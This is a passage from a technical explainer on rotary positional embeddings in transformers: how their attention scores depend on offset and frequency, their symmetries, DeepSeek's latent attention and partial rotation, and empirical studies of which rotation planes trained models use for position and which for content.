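The first key equals the query, so both phases are zero and the score is $\cos\delta + \cos 0.01\delta$ at offset $\delta$. At offset 3, the fast plane contributes −0.99, which almost cancels the slow plane's contribution. The score depends only on the offset. For example, the fast plane rotates a query at position 7 to $(0.754, 0.657)$ and a key at position 4 to $(-0.654, -0.757)$, and their dot product is −0.99. At positions 107 and 104, both vectors are different, but their dot product is still −0.99.

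The second key's fast-plane component is three radians ahead of the query's, so its score peaks three tokens back. The query matches the first key better at offset 0 and the second better at offset 3, so RoPE has no fixed positional kernel.

The third key uses only the slow plane, so its score hardly changes over short distances. At that range, a slow plane can compare content almost independently of position. At offset 314, however, it has made half a turn and contributes −1, so matching content lowers the score.

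### Does the score fall with distance?

Su and colleagues present a long-term decay of the score as one of RoPE's useful properties. They treat the query and key parts in each plane as complex numbers and combine them into a product $h_r$ with length $A_r$ and angle $\phi_r$. Their result is the bound

$$|s_{ij}| \le \max_r |h_{r+1} - h_r| \; \sum_r |S_{r+1}|, \qquad S_r = \sum_{l<r} e^{\mathrm{i}(i-j)\omega_l}$$

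where $\mathrm{i}$ is the imaginary unit and $h$ is zero after the last plane. At larger offsets the planes point in more varied directions, so the terms of $S_r$ tend to cancel and the bound tends to fall.

The bound is very loose. For 64 planes that each contribute 1 at offset 0, it gives 2,080, while the actual score is 64. It also doesn't determine which of two scores below it is larger. The first key in the table has almost the same score at offset 6 as at offset 0, and the second has its highest score at offset 3. Li points out that the cosines oscillate, so for an arbitrary query and key, the score need not decrease steadily with offset. A RoPE head can still learn to favour nearby tokens.

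### A different matrix at every offset

Substituting $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and $k_j = W_K x_j$ into the score gives

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top M_{i-j}\, x_j, \qquad M_\delta = W_Q^\top R(-\delta)\, W_K$$

RoPE replaces a head's single query-key matrix with a family of matrices $M_\delta$, one for each offset $\delta$, so a pair of tokens that match well at one offset may match badly at another. Each $M_\delta$ has rank at most $d_h$, just like the single matrix it replaces. (Su and colleagues print the product without the transpose on $W_Q$, evidently by mistake.)

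The family is far from arbitrary. Let $W_Q^{(r)}$ and $W_K^{(r)}$ be the two rows of each matrix that produce plane $r$. Then

$$M_\delta = \sum_r \big( \cos(\delta\omega_r)\, C_r + \sin(\delta\omega_r)\, D_r \big)$$

$$C_r = W_Q^{(r)\top} W_K^{(r)}, \qquad D_r = W_Q^{(r)\top} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} W_K^{(r)}$$

A head with 128 coordinates thus learns 128 matrices of rank at most 2 from the same weights as before, and these are combined in proportions set in advance for each offset. As with sinusoidal vectors, the sine terms let an encoder distinguish a key to the left of the query from one to the right.

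The ordinary product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the head's query-key matrix only at $\delta = 0$, when a token attends to itself. An interpretation of a RoPE head based on this product alone, in the manner of Elhage and colleagues, can therefore be wrong about all the other tokens. How quickly the error grows with distance depends on which planes the head uses. With 128 coordinates, 47 of the 64 planes turn by less than one radian over 10 tokens, 31 over 100 tokens and 15 over 1,000. The matrix stays nearly the same at moderate distances if the head mainly uses slow planes, but is clearly different after a single token if it uses the fastest plane. Which frequencies trained heads rely on is an empirical question.

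### Multiplying instead of adding

The original Transformer applies the same rotations to a constant vector and adds the result to the token embedding, whereas RoPE applies them to the token's own query and key. In the original scheme, the sinusoidal vector for position $i$ is $S_i\, p_0$, where $p_0 = (0, 1, 0, 1, \dots)$ is the vector for position 0, so the first-layer input is $e_i + S_i\, p_0$. The blocks of $S_i$ turn in the opposite direction from RoPE's only because Vaswani and colleagues list the sine before the cosine.

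EleutherAI describes two ways in which RoPE differs from sinusoidal encoding. RoPE mixes pairs of coordinates instead of changing each coordinate separately, and it multiplies instead of adding a term. These amount to the same difference, since RoPE mixes each pair by multiplying it by a rotation matrix.

Adding a position vector splits the first-layer score into four terms, one of which depends only on the positions. RoPE's first-layer score is a single term, $e_i^\top M_{i-j}\, e_j$, which always involves both tokens. If the query or the key is zero in a rotation plane, that plane contributes nothing to the score at any distance.

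A RoPE head can still attend by position alone if its queries and keys contain constant parts. Suppose every query equals a vector $u$ that has length 1 in each plane, and every key equals $R(n)\,u$. The score is then

$$u^\top R(j-i)\,R(n)\,u = \sum_r \cos\big((i-j-n)\,\omega_r\big)$$

which is largest $n$ tokens back. Apart from a scale factor and the different set of frequencies, this is the score of the sinusoidal look-back head. Learned constants added to queries and keys can supply the constant parts, as can a direction that all residual-stream vectors share.

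RoPE also makes attention scores depend on position only through relative distance, for any $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Shifting the whole text by $c$ rotates the query and key by the same extra amount, which cancels because $R(i+c)^\top R(j+c) = R(j-i)$. In the sinusoidal model, such a shift leaves the position-position term unchanged only if the query-key matrix belongs to a small family. However, RoPE gives the head less choice of frequencies. A 64-coordinate head that reads sinusoidal vectors can use any selection of up to 32 of the stream's 256 frequencies for exact distance-only scores, while a RoPE head of that size has 32 preset ones.

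Every layer has to apply the rotation again. In a post by EleutherAI, rotating a batch of queries and keys took 5.3 milliseconds, compared with 2.1 for adding position vectors to it, but training slowed by only 1–3% overall because large matrix products take up most of the time. Models with about 125 million parameters reached a validation loss of 2.759 with RoPE, 2.801 with T5's learned bias and 2.809 with learned absolute embeddings. At about 1.4 billion parameters, on a different dataset, the losses were 2.173, 2.223 and 2.240, in the same order. EleutherAI reports no repeated runs, so the ranking is more informative than the exact gaps.

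### Why the head's coordinates acquire meaning

In a head without RoPE, individual query and key coordinates have no meaning of their own. For any invertible matrix $\Lambda$, one can replace $W_Q$ by $\Lambda W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $\Lambda^{-\top} W_K$, where $\Lambda^{-\top}$ is the transposed inverse. The two changes cancel:

$$(\Lambda q_i)^\top (\Lambda^{-\top} k_j) = q_i^\top \Lambda^\top \Lambda^{-\top} k_j = q_i^\top k_j$$

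Without RoPE, multiplying a head's queries by an invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and its keys by $\Lambda^{-\top}$ changes the weights but not the scores, because $\Lambda^\top$ and $\Lambda^{-\top}$ cancel in the query-key product. RoPE puts a rotation between them that depends on the offset between the two tokens, so they cancel at every offset only if $\Lambda$ commutes with all the rotations.

The example with $q = k = (1, 0, 1, 0)$ shows the restriction. An ordinary 45-degree rotation that mixes the first and third coordinates can move both vectors entirely into the fast plane, as $(\sqrt2, 0, 0, 0)$, or entirely into the slow plane, as $(0, 0, \sqrt2, 0)$, depending on its direction. The plain dot product is 2 in all three versions, but at offset 3 the rotary score is 0.01 for the original, −1.98 for the fast version and 2.00 for the slow version.

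If all the frequencies differ, $\Lambda$ cannot move anything between planes. A component moved from a fast plane to a slow one would change with distance at the slow rate, and no change to the keys could correct that. Within one plane, $\Lambda$ has to commute with a rotation, so its block must have the form

$$c_r \begin{pmatrix} \cos\psi_r & -\sin\psi_r \\ \sin\psi_r & \cos\psi_r \end{pmatrix}$$

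This block multiplies the query's length by $c_r$ and rotates it by $\psi_r$. The matching change divides the key's length by $c_r$ and rotates it by the same $\psi_r$. The amplitude $A_r$ and the phase $\phi_r$ do not change, so they describe the head itself rather than an arbitrary choice of weights.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* proves that no other transformations of this kind preserve the function of a RoPE attention layer, apart from reordering the heads and changing the basis of the values. Each plane that RoPE rotates has two free numbers, so a head with 128 coordinates has 128 free numbers, compared with 16,384 for a general matrix. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) extends the count to grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head, so they must change together. In a layer with 32 query heads of size 128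 and 8 shared key heads, the query-key side has 1,024 free numbers, compared with 524,288 for 32 separate heads without RoPE.

Each plane therefore has a meaning, in that we can measure how much of a score comes from its frequency, but the individual coordinates within it have none because $\psi_r$ is arbitrary. The pairing of coordinates also becomes part of the model. Some implementations pair neighbouring coordinates, while others pair each coordinate in the first half with the corresponding one in the second half. Either convention works, but Li points out that the weights and the rotation code must use the same one.

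Lengths and angles across several planes still depend on the choice of weights. For example, the keys $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ have a cosine of 0. If we triple every key's components in the fast plane and divide every query's components there by three, all scores stay the same, but the cosine between the two keys becomes 0.8. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) use symmetries of this kind to argue that cosine similarities between queries or keys are not properties of the model's function, with or without RoPE. These changes of basis do not affect the residual stream, so they give no reason to distrust cosines measured there.

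RoPE does not change the output-value matrix, so multiplying $W_V$ by any invertible matrix still cancels against its inverse in $W_O$. If the model also rotated the values by position, the head would write $a_{ij} W_O R(j) W_V x_j$, which would put the key's absolute position directly into the residual stream.

This asymmetry affects quantization, which stores a model's weights and activations with fewer bits. Outliers, or unusually large entries, cause large rounding errors, but a change of basis can spread each outlier over many coordinates. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses rotations of the value space for this purpose. For 128 coordinates, these rotations have 8,128 degrees of freedom, while the rotations that commute with RoPE have only 64. *GaugeQuant* does not use the RoPE-commuting rotations, on the grounds that 64 degrees of freedom are too few to suppress outliers.

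### Latent attention and the rotation in the middle

Models that generate text store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache. Ordinary RoPE works well with this cache because each rotated key $R(j)\,k_j$ depends only on its own token and position. The model can therefore compute it once and reuse it for all later queries.

Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its model DeepSeek-V2, shrinks the cache by storing one short vector per token for all heads together. DeepSeek (2024) sets out the equations in the technical report on DeepSeek-V3. In simplified notation, a matrix $W_D$ compresses the stream, and each head reconstructs its keys and values from the result:

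$$c_j = W_D\, x_j, \qquad k_j = W_{UK}\, c_j, \qquad v_j = W_{UV}\, c_j$$

Without a rotation, the model does not even have to reconstruct the keys. The score is $x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_{UK})\, c_j$, and the product in brackets is one fixed matrix that can be computed in advance. RoPE would turn the score into

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top\, R(j-i)\, W_{UK}\, c_j$$

The rotation now sits between the two matrices and depends on the offset, so no single product can replace them. The model would have to recompute the keys of all earlier tokens at every step, or store every head's rotated keys and lose most of the saving.

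DeepSeek therefore splits each query and key into two parts. The content part, with superscript $C$, comes from compressed vectors and never rotates. A shorter rotary part, with superscript $R$, comes from separate matrices, and all heads share the same rotary key. The score adds the two:

$$s_{ij} = q_i^{C\top} k_j^C + q_i^{R\top} R(j-i)\, k_j^R$$

The head then divides by $\sqrt{d_h + d_h^R}$, where $d_h^R$ is the length of the rotary part. The first term contributes a fixed query-key matrix that the model can merge, and the second contributes a small family of matrices that vary with the offset. The values have no rotary part, so the model can also merge $W_O$ and $W_{UV}$.

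The cache holds only $c_j$ and the rotated $k_j^R$. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives their sizes in DeepSeek-V2 as $4d_h$ and $d_h/2$, a total of $4.5\,d_h$ numbers per token per layer. Ordinary attention stores $2d_h$ per head, so the same cache would hold only 2.25 of its heads.

The split adds the content and position scores before the softmax, not two sets of attention weights as the review describes. The exponentials of the two parts therefore multiply, so a token has to score reasonably well on both content and position to receive much weight. If the weights were added, scoring well on one would be enough. The review also suggests that the separate rotary part probably accounts for a gain in performance, but notes that nobody has reported an experiment isolating its effect.

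### Rotating only some coordinates

Latent attention adds a rotary part to an unrotated one to keep the cache small. Several models without latent attention use partial rotary embedding, which similarly rotates only a fraction of each head's ordinary coordinates. An unrotated pair of coordinates is a plane with frequency 0, so it contributes $A_r \cos\phi_r$ at every distance. It can therefore compare content over any length of text, whereas even the slowest rotating plane eventually contributes a negative score for a matching query and key.

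EleutherAI's Pythia-1B has heads with 256 coordinates and rotates 64 of them, in 32 planes. Only these planes are fixed. The other 192 coordinates all have a frequency of 0, so the basis among them can still be chosen freely.

Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026), in *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, list the fractions that well-known models use.

| Rotated share of each head | Models |
|---|---|
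| 25% | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, Qwen3-Next |
| 40% | Phi-2 |
| 50% | Nemotron-4-340B, GLM-4.5 |
| 100% | Llama, most of the Qwen series |

The choice of 25% rests on little evidence. According to Khan and colleagues, only the GPT-NeoX paper had discussed the fraction before, and judging by its public logs, it appears to have been tested on a model with 124 million parameters trained on 82 million tokens.

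Khan and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Pythia-style models with about 1 billion, on datasets of 100 billion tokens. They rotated between 0 and 100% of each head's dimensions. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama-style models, all versions that rotated at least 10% ended with nearly the same training loss, while those with no rotation or a single rotated plane ended higher. Losses varied slightly more among the 8-billion-parameter versions with RoPE, but were still clearly lower than the loss of the version without it. On texts of 8,192 tokens, the 10% version began to fall slightly behind those with 25% or more.

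In RoPE's formula the first plane has frequency 1, so alone it gives offsets 0 and 6 almost the same score, as in the four-coordinate example. This ambiguity may explain the weak result for a single plane, and a few slower planes remove most of it. The explanation fits the losses, but Khan and colleagues did not test it and leave the mechanism open.

Training also became unstable for two of their unrotated models, the Pythia-style one and the 1-billion-parameter Llama-style one on 8,192-token texts. Normalising the queries and keys stabilised training, but the Pythia-style model still ended with a higher loss than the versions with enough rotation. On nine of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, all versions with some rotation performed about equally well. But on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) dropped substantially once the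 rotated share reached 10%.

The paper's headline memory saving of up to tenfold applies to the table of sines and cosines used in the rotation, not to the much larger key-value cache. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the table's size matters mainly for extremely long texts.

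## Do trained rotary heads keep position and content apart?

RoPE multiplies content by position inside every rotation plane, so the architecture reserves no coordinates for either. Training could still assign some planes to position and others to content. Fast planes distinguish neighbouring positions well but compare content badly, and slow planes do the reverse.

*Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) argues that trained models use fast planes for position and slow planes for content. It offers this as an alternative to the idea that RoPE helps by making scores decay with distance. The paper proves that for independent Gaussian queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance, so it does not decay.

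### Which planes hold the longest queries and keys?

Barbero and colleagues studied Gemma 7B, an open Google model whose heads have 256 coordinates and therefore 128 rotation planes. For each plane, they averaged the lengths of the query and key parts over ten Shakespeare quotes and the 16 heads of each layer. The product of the two lengths is the plane's amplitude.

In every layer, the slow planes held the longest parts. The fast planes contributed noticeably mainly in the first and last layers. Queries showed almost the same pattern on Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic. The values, which RoPE doesn't rotate, didn't show this pattern, which suggests that the rotation causes it.

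Llama 3.1 8B has a similar profile, although its slowest planes turn more than forty times slower than Gemma's. The long parts begin at planes that turn about 0.0006 radians per token in Gemma and 0.0003 in Llama, so a plane's speed seems to matter more than its rank among the head's planes.

This evidence is correlational, and the lengths give only an upper limit on each plane's influence. A long query part has no effect on attention if it adds the same amount to every key's score. Barbero and colleagues also acknowledge that the parts in the middle planes are short but not zero, so these planes may still contribute.

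### Heads that attend at a fixed distance

Two first-layer heads in Gemma 7B rely unusually heavily on the fastest planes. Each token attends to itself in head 5 and to the previous token in head 8. A head in the last layer of both Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B also uses fast planes to attend to the current token.

The rotary look-back construction, in which constant queries and keys line up at a chosen distance, explains why these heads need fast planes. For a distance of one token, a plane with amplitude $A$ contributes

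$$A\cos\big((i-j-1)\,\omega\big)$$

to the score. For the previous token to score 5 more than its neighbours, $A$ must be about 11 if $\omega = 1$, but about a billion if $\omega = 0.0001$.

Barbero and colleagues tested whether the heads follow this construction by comparing their scores with $|q_i||k_j|$, the highest score possible for vectors of those lengths. On a short example, the two Gemma heads that attend to the current token reached roughly 70 to 90% of this maximum. The previous-token head reached only 18 to 45%, so it matches the construction less closely. Its score for the previous token was still at least 10 higher than for the current one, which gives the previous token over 20,000 times the weight.

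A NoPE head that reads only token embeddings cannot do this. If a word occurs twice in a row, both copies have the same key and receive equal weight, so neither can get more than half. The proof applies only to a head in isolation, because a head in a later layer could use positional information from earlier layers.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, systematically searched Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for heads that attend at a fixed offset. Such a head produces a diagonal line, or slash, in a plot of its attention weights. The researchers called a head slash-dominant if it gave an average weight of at least 0.1 to the token at some fixed offset. They used 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each and excluded the first four positions, which attract unusually high attention. All three models had slash-dominant heads at offsets between 0 and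 4.

On prompts of random tokens, most of these heads kept at least half of the average weight they had at that offset on real text, and many had more. Their attention patterns therefore depend little on what the text means.

The reason is that the queries or keys hardly differ between tokens. Cheng and colleagues stacked a text's query or key vectors, before rotation, into a matrix and calculated the share of its total squared size that lies along a single direction. In each model, this share averaged above 90% across the slash-dominant heads for the queries, the keys or both. The vectors' lengths varied by at most 12% relative to their mean. When both queries and keys are nearly constant, the amplitudes and phases in RoPE's sum of cosines are too, so the score depends almost entirely on the offset. If only the keys are constant, the score still doesn't depend on the content of the tokens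 the head can attend to, but the query could determine which offset scores highest.

In the first layers of Gemma and Llama, the constant part comes from a direction that all token embeddings share. In Qwen, it comes from large learned constants that the model adds to queries and keys. The residual stream vectors still vary widely between tokens, so the head can attend by position and copy the content there.

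To find out which planes produce the slash, Cheng and colleagues divided the planes into fast, medium and slow groups, switched off the rotation in six planes from one group at a time, and recomputed the attention weights. The fast planes had the largest effect, followed by the medium and then the slow ones. This is causal evidence from trained models, but only about the attention pattern, not the model's predictions.

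Llama and Qwen also have heads with slashes at offsets above 500, such as 937 and 1,934 in Qwen. These slashes are much weaker. The threshold for this group was an average weight of only 0.001, while uniform attention over 6,000 tokens would give between 0.0002 and 0.0005, depending on the offset. In these heads too, the queries or keys are almost constant and the fast planes matter most.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that gradient descent produces a previous-token head in a small two-layer model. But they assume that all token embeddings share a direction, that the cosines of the planes reading this direction add up to a sharp peak, and that content occupies only very slow planes. The proof therefore shows that separating position and content in this way is sufficient for such a head to form, but it doesn't show that training creates the separation.

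### What the slow planes do

Another head in Gemma 7B uses both position and content. If the previous token is an apostrophe, as for the *m* in *I'm*, the head attends to it. Otherwise it attends to the BOS token, which marks the start of the text. Barbero and colleagues find that the head uses fast planes to restrict the search to the previous token and one slow plane to select the BOS token.

The slow plane turns by about 0.0002 radians per token. For ordinary tokens, the query part is approximately the same vector, and so is the key part:

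$$q \approx \begin{pmatrix} -4.1 \\ 11.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_{\text{ordinary}} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 11.2 \\ -3.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_{\text{BOS}} \approx \begin{pmatrix} -2.5 \\ 1.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Before rotation, the dot product is −85.5 with an ordinary key and 24.9 with the BOS key. The difference divided by $\sqrt{256}$ is 6.9, so this plane alone would give the BOS token about 1,000 times as much weight as an ordinary token.

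The plane turns by 1.64 radians, slightly more than a quarter turn, over Gemma's 8,000-token context. The head still works because the phases give BOS and ordinary tokens contributions of opposite sign throughout that context, though not far beyond it. By the cosine formula, the BOS contribution first rises with distance, is still about 21 at 8,000 tokens and becomes negative only after about 11,300, while the contribution of ordinary tokens stays negative up to about 12,100.

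This slow plane detects the BOS token, so it is a content plane. But that token is always at position 0, so detecting it also locates the start of the text.

Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotation plane cannot match content reliably over unlimited distances. If the plane's rotation per token is not a rational fraction of a full turn, the angle eventually comes arbitrarily close to any value. In a long enough text, one can therefore rearrange the tokens so that the right one gets a negative score and a wrong one a positive score. The theorem covers only one plane, but it suggests why models for long texts use slower rotations. With the standard base of 10,000, the slowest planes would complete about two turns over the 128,000-token context of Llama 3.1. The model instead uses a base of 500,000, which reduces this to about a twentieth of a turn.

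*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) tested the slow planes by intervening in trained models. Retrieval heads copy needed information from far back in the text. The models had to recall a random passphrase hidden in passages from old books. Setting 32 of the 128 coordinates in the retrieval heads to zero reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.18 when the coordinates belonged to the slowest planes, but only to 0.98 when they were chosen at random. The same change in other heads of the same layers had no effect.

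The effect had the same direction in five models from the OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, though the larger models had only one run each. The result extends an earlier finding by Chiang and Yogatama on question answering over long texts. Slow planes tend to have the longest query and key parts, so setting them to zero could do more damage simply because it removes more of the score. But Bayram reports that frequency, not the size of the query weights, determines which coordinates matter, which makes this explanation less likely.

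*Untwisting RoPE* (2026) provides similar evidence from an intervention in image generators. Scaling down the fast components of the keys from a reference image shifts attention from regions in the same place to regions with similar content, such as a cat's ear.

### Removing the slowest rotations

If heads use the slow planes to match content, rotating those planes should be unnecessary or even harmful. Barbero and colleagues therefore propose p-RoPE, which keeps the fastest fraction $p$ of the rotation frequencies and sets the rest to zero. With $p = 0.75$, planes slower than about 0.001 radians per token no longer rotate, including those where Gemma 7B's queries and keys have their largest norms.

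They trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters from scratch on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, separately on Wikipedia and on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. The table gives perplexity on held-out text (lower is better).

| Planes that rotate | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| All, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
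| Fastest 75% (p-RoPE) | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest 25% (p-RoPE) | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Slowest 75% | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| 75%, ordinary partial rotary embedding | 4.454 | 6.456 |

The version with $p = 0.75$ has the lowest perplexity on both datasets, but its advantage over full RoPE is only about 0.5% on Wikipedia and 0.01% on FlanV2. Barbero and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the results are better evidence that the slowest rotations are unnecessary than that removing them helps. The texts were also too short to test the expected benefit for long contexts.

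The version without the fastest quarter is harder to reconcile with a strict division between planes for position and planes for content. Its fastest remaining plane turns by only 0.1 radians per token, yet it does slightly better than full RoPE on Wikipedia and only slightly worse on FlanV2. A model trained without the fastest planes can evidently get most of the positional information it needs from the others. Rotating only the fastest quarter still provides 83% of full RoPE's improvement over NoPE on Wikipedia and 66% on FlanV2. Fast planes are therefore useful for position, but no single quarter of the planes is essential.

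### Positional and symbolic behaviour

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines positional and symbolic behavior without referring to frequencies. For a fixed query, let $u(k, j)$ be the score that the token from position $k$ would get if it stood at position $j$. A head behaves positionally on a text if the score depends only on the position, so that $u(k,j) = u(j,j)$ for all $k$ and $j$. It behaves symbolically if the score depends only on the token, so that $u(j,k) = u(j,j)$ for all $k$ and $j$. A NoPE head is always symbolic in this sense, and a RoPE head with identical keys is always positional.

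Their main theorem concerns heads that come close to both. For two positions $j$ and $k$ drawn at random,

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(u(j,j)\big) \le \mathbb{E}\big[(u(k,j) - u(j,j))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(u(j,k) - u(j,j))^2\big]$$

The first term on the right is zero for a positional head and the second is zero for a symbolic one. The proof goes from one token's score to another's in two steps, first exchanging the token and then moving it to the other position. If neither step changes the score, all scores are equal and the head attends uniformly.

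The theorem rules out focused heads that are both fully positional and fully symbolic, but not heads that mix the two. An ALiBi head whose scores vary with content is neither fully positional nor fully symbolic, and the same could be true of most RoPE heads.

Urrutia and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a list of 256 sentences such as *Alice likes the color Red* and asked which colour one person liked. They then swapped pairs of sentences. A head's positional score rises if its attention weights stay in place after a swap, and its symbolic score rises if they move with the sentences. Heads in early layers were mostly positional and those in late layers more symbolic. When they scored each rotation plane separately, slow planes behaved symbolically and moderately fast planes positionally. Two Llama 3.2 and two Qwen2 models had similar profiles.

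Part of this pattern follows from the rotation speeds. The 256 sentences contain roughly 1,500 tokens, and a plane with a speed of 0.0001 radians per token turns by only 0.15 radians over that length, so it will look symbolic for almost any learned weights. Training can still change how strongly a head relies on each plane.

The fastest planes scored high on both measures, which by the theorem means nearly uniform attention. This may partly be an effect of the method, which averages the weights over each sentence. A sentence has about six tokens, and the fastest plane completes a turn every 6.3 tokens, so averaging mostly cancels its peaks and troughs. The test can therefore miss the sharp previous-token heads that Barbero and colleagues found.

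Whole heads were less clearly divided than individual planes. The first head in layer 12, for example, scored fairly high on both measures because it used slow and intermediate planes together. The heads' scores also shifted from mainly symbolic to more positional as the queried sentence moved from the beginning of the list towards the end. The labels therefore describe a head only on a particular input.

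### Tasks that control the available frequencies

Urrutia and colleagues then trained tiny transformers with one layer, one head and a single rotation plane. Each text had 32 tokens plus a query, and they set the plane's rotation speed to values from zero to one full turn over the text.

In the index task, the query is a number and the model must return the symbol at that position. A symbolic head cannot solve this task because its output stays the same when the symbols change places. In the retrieval task, the text pairs symbols with numbers, and the model must return the number paired with the queried symbol. A simple positional head cannot solve this task. As expected, models whose plane turned too slowly failed the index task, and models whose plane turned too fast failed the retrieval task.

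The errors also depended on where the answer was. On the index task with a slow plane, accuracy was lowest in the middle of the text. A slow plane gives nearby positions almost the same score, and a position in the middle has close neighbours on both sides. On the retrieval task with a fast plane, accuracy was lowest at the two ends. The theoretical solution aligns the query for the middle of the text, so the rotation distorts matches most at the ends.

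A third task combines the two demands. The queried symbol occurs twice with different numbers, and the model must return the number from the later occurrence. Models with one plane failed, but models with one unrotated plane and one slowly rotating plane succeeded. In the theoretical solution, the unrotated plane matches the symbol and the rotating plane adds a small bonus for recent positions. With 16 symbols spread evenly around a circle, the second plane must rotate by less than about 0.012 radians per token, or a recent wrong symbol could outscore the right one.

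These experiments are causal, since only the available frequency changes between models. They show which frequencies suit a job. But a model with a single plane has to use that plane, whereas a large model can spread a job over many planes, heads and layers, so the experiments don't show how large models divide the work.

Whether a plane is "fast" or "slow" also depends on the length of the text. The theoretical index head makes half a turn over the whole text, so it turns about 0.1 radians per token in a 33-token text and 0.0004 in an 8,000-token text. The slower speed is within the range where Gemma 7B has its longest queries and keys, which Barbero and colleagues associate with content. A slow plane can therefore encode approximate position over long distances while it compares content over short ones.

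*AdaRoPE* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for a simplified retrieval problem, proving that the frequencies a head uses must lie in a range that depends on the length of its target window. In the corresponding experiment, a head with standard frequencies used almost only one plane, while a head with learned frequencies used all its planes and was more accurate.

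## How does position reach the residual stream when no position vector is added?

RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE do not add position to the value vectors, so position can reach the residual stream only indirectly, through the left context, which the causal mask makes different for each token. This works only if the tokens in the text differ from one another.

### A text of one repeated token

Suppose a text consists of one token repeated many times, with no BOS token in front. In the first layer every position has the same value vector $v$, so a head writes

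$$W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j = W_O v \sum_j a_{ij} = W_O v$$

If a text repeats one token and no position vector is added, every position enters the first layer with the same vector. The attention weights may vary with position, but they always sum to 1, so attention outputs the same vector at every position. LayerNorm and the MLP apply the same function at every position, so the vectors also stay identical across positions in every later layer. Apart from rounding errors, the vector at position 500 therefore equals that of a text containing the token once, and the model's output does not depend on the number of copies.

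The argument covers RoPE, ALiBi, T5's bias and NoPE. It fails for GPT-2, which adds a different vector to the input at each position, and for Shaw and colleagues' scheme, which adds distance vectors to the values.

When a RoPE model reads ordinary text, the first token often has massive activations, a few entries in its stream vector that are far larger than the rest. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, gave five RoPE models texts of 64 identical tokens without a BOS token. In Llama-3.2-3B, every token had massive activations, as the argument predicts. When they inserted one different token, the copies before it kept their massive activations and those after it lost them.

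Real prompts usually start with a BOS token or other text, which breaks the exact symmetry. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that the symmetry returns in the limit if the positional scheme is bounded and acts only on queries and keys. When a fixed prefix is followed by $n$ copies of a token, the vector of the last copy converges to that of the token alone as $n$ grows. The copies increasingly outnumber the prefix, so the prefix's share of the attention goes to zero. ALiBi's penalty isn't bounded, but in the first layer it only makes the distant prefix lose attention weight sooner.

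Convergence can be slow if the prefix attracts much attention. If a BOS token's scaled score is 5 higher than each copy's, it gets 148 times as much weight as a single copy. It still gets 60% of the attention after 100 copies, 13% after 1,000 and 1.5% after 10,000.

Yona and colleagues observed the convergence in Llama-2-7B. They compared the first attention layer's output for a single word with its output for the same word after a BOS token, a short prefix and up to 500 repetitions of the word. The difference shrank as the number of repetitions grew. With enough repetitions, the copies also had the unusually long stream vectors normally found at the first token. This took about 450 copies in Llama-1-7B, 1,000 in Llama-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Repeating some tokens, such as *dust*, did not have this effect in Llama-2, so the number of repetitions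 is not the only factor.

### Counting tokens with an average

A single distinctive token at the start is enough to encode position. Let a head attend equally to all the tokens it can see, and let its value be $v$ for the BOS token and zero for all others. At position $i$ it averages $i+1$ values, only one of which is nonzero, and writes

$$\frac{1}{i+1}\, W_O v$$

The stream now contains a fixed direction whose strength is 0.5 at position 1, 0.1 at position 9 and 0.01 at position 99. Later heads and MLPs can read it like any other part of the stream.

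The signal becomes less precise with distance, because each additional token changes a long average less than a short one. The signal at neighbouring positions differs by $1/((i+1)(i+2))$, which shrinks roughly as $1/i^2$. A head can better distinguish positions far from the start by giving the BOS token a higher attention score. If the exponentiated score of BOS is $c$ times that of every other token, its weight is $c/(c+i)$.

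| Position | Uniform head | Change to next position | Head with $c = 100$ | Change to next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.990 | 0.0097 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.0091 | 0.917 | 0.0083 |
| 99 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.503 | 0.0025 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.091 | 0.00008 |

Several heads with different values of $c$ could cover different parts of the text. But even the best $c$ for a given position separates it from its neighbour by only about $1/(4i)$, so resolution still falls as $i$ grows. Rounding limits resolution further, because adjacent bf16 numbers differ by 0.4 to 0.8% of their size. Beyond about 250 tokens, many neighbouring positions round to the same value in the uniform head.

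NoPE permits this head directly. A RoPE head can come close if its queries and keys have no components in the planes that rotate noticeably over the length of the text. In ALiBi, the result depends on the slope. At slope 1/256, the weight on BOS at position 99 is 0.008, almost the uniform value. At slope 1/2, the weight has already fallen to 0.004 by position 9, so a head with a steep slope can mark only the first few tokens.

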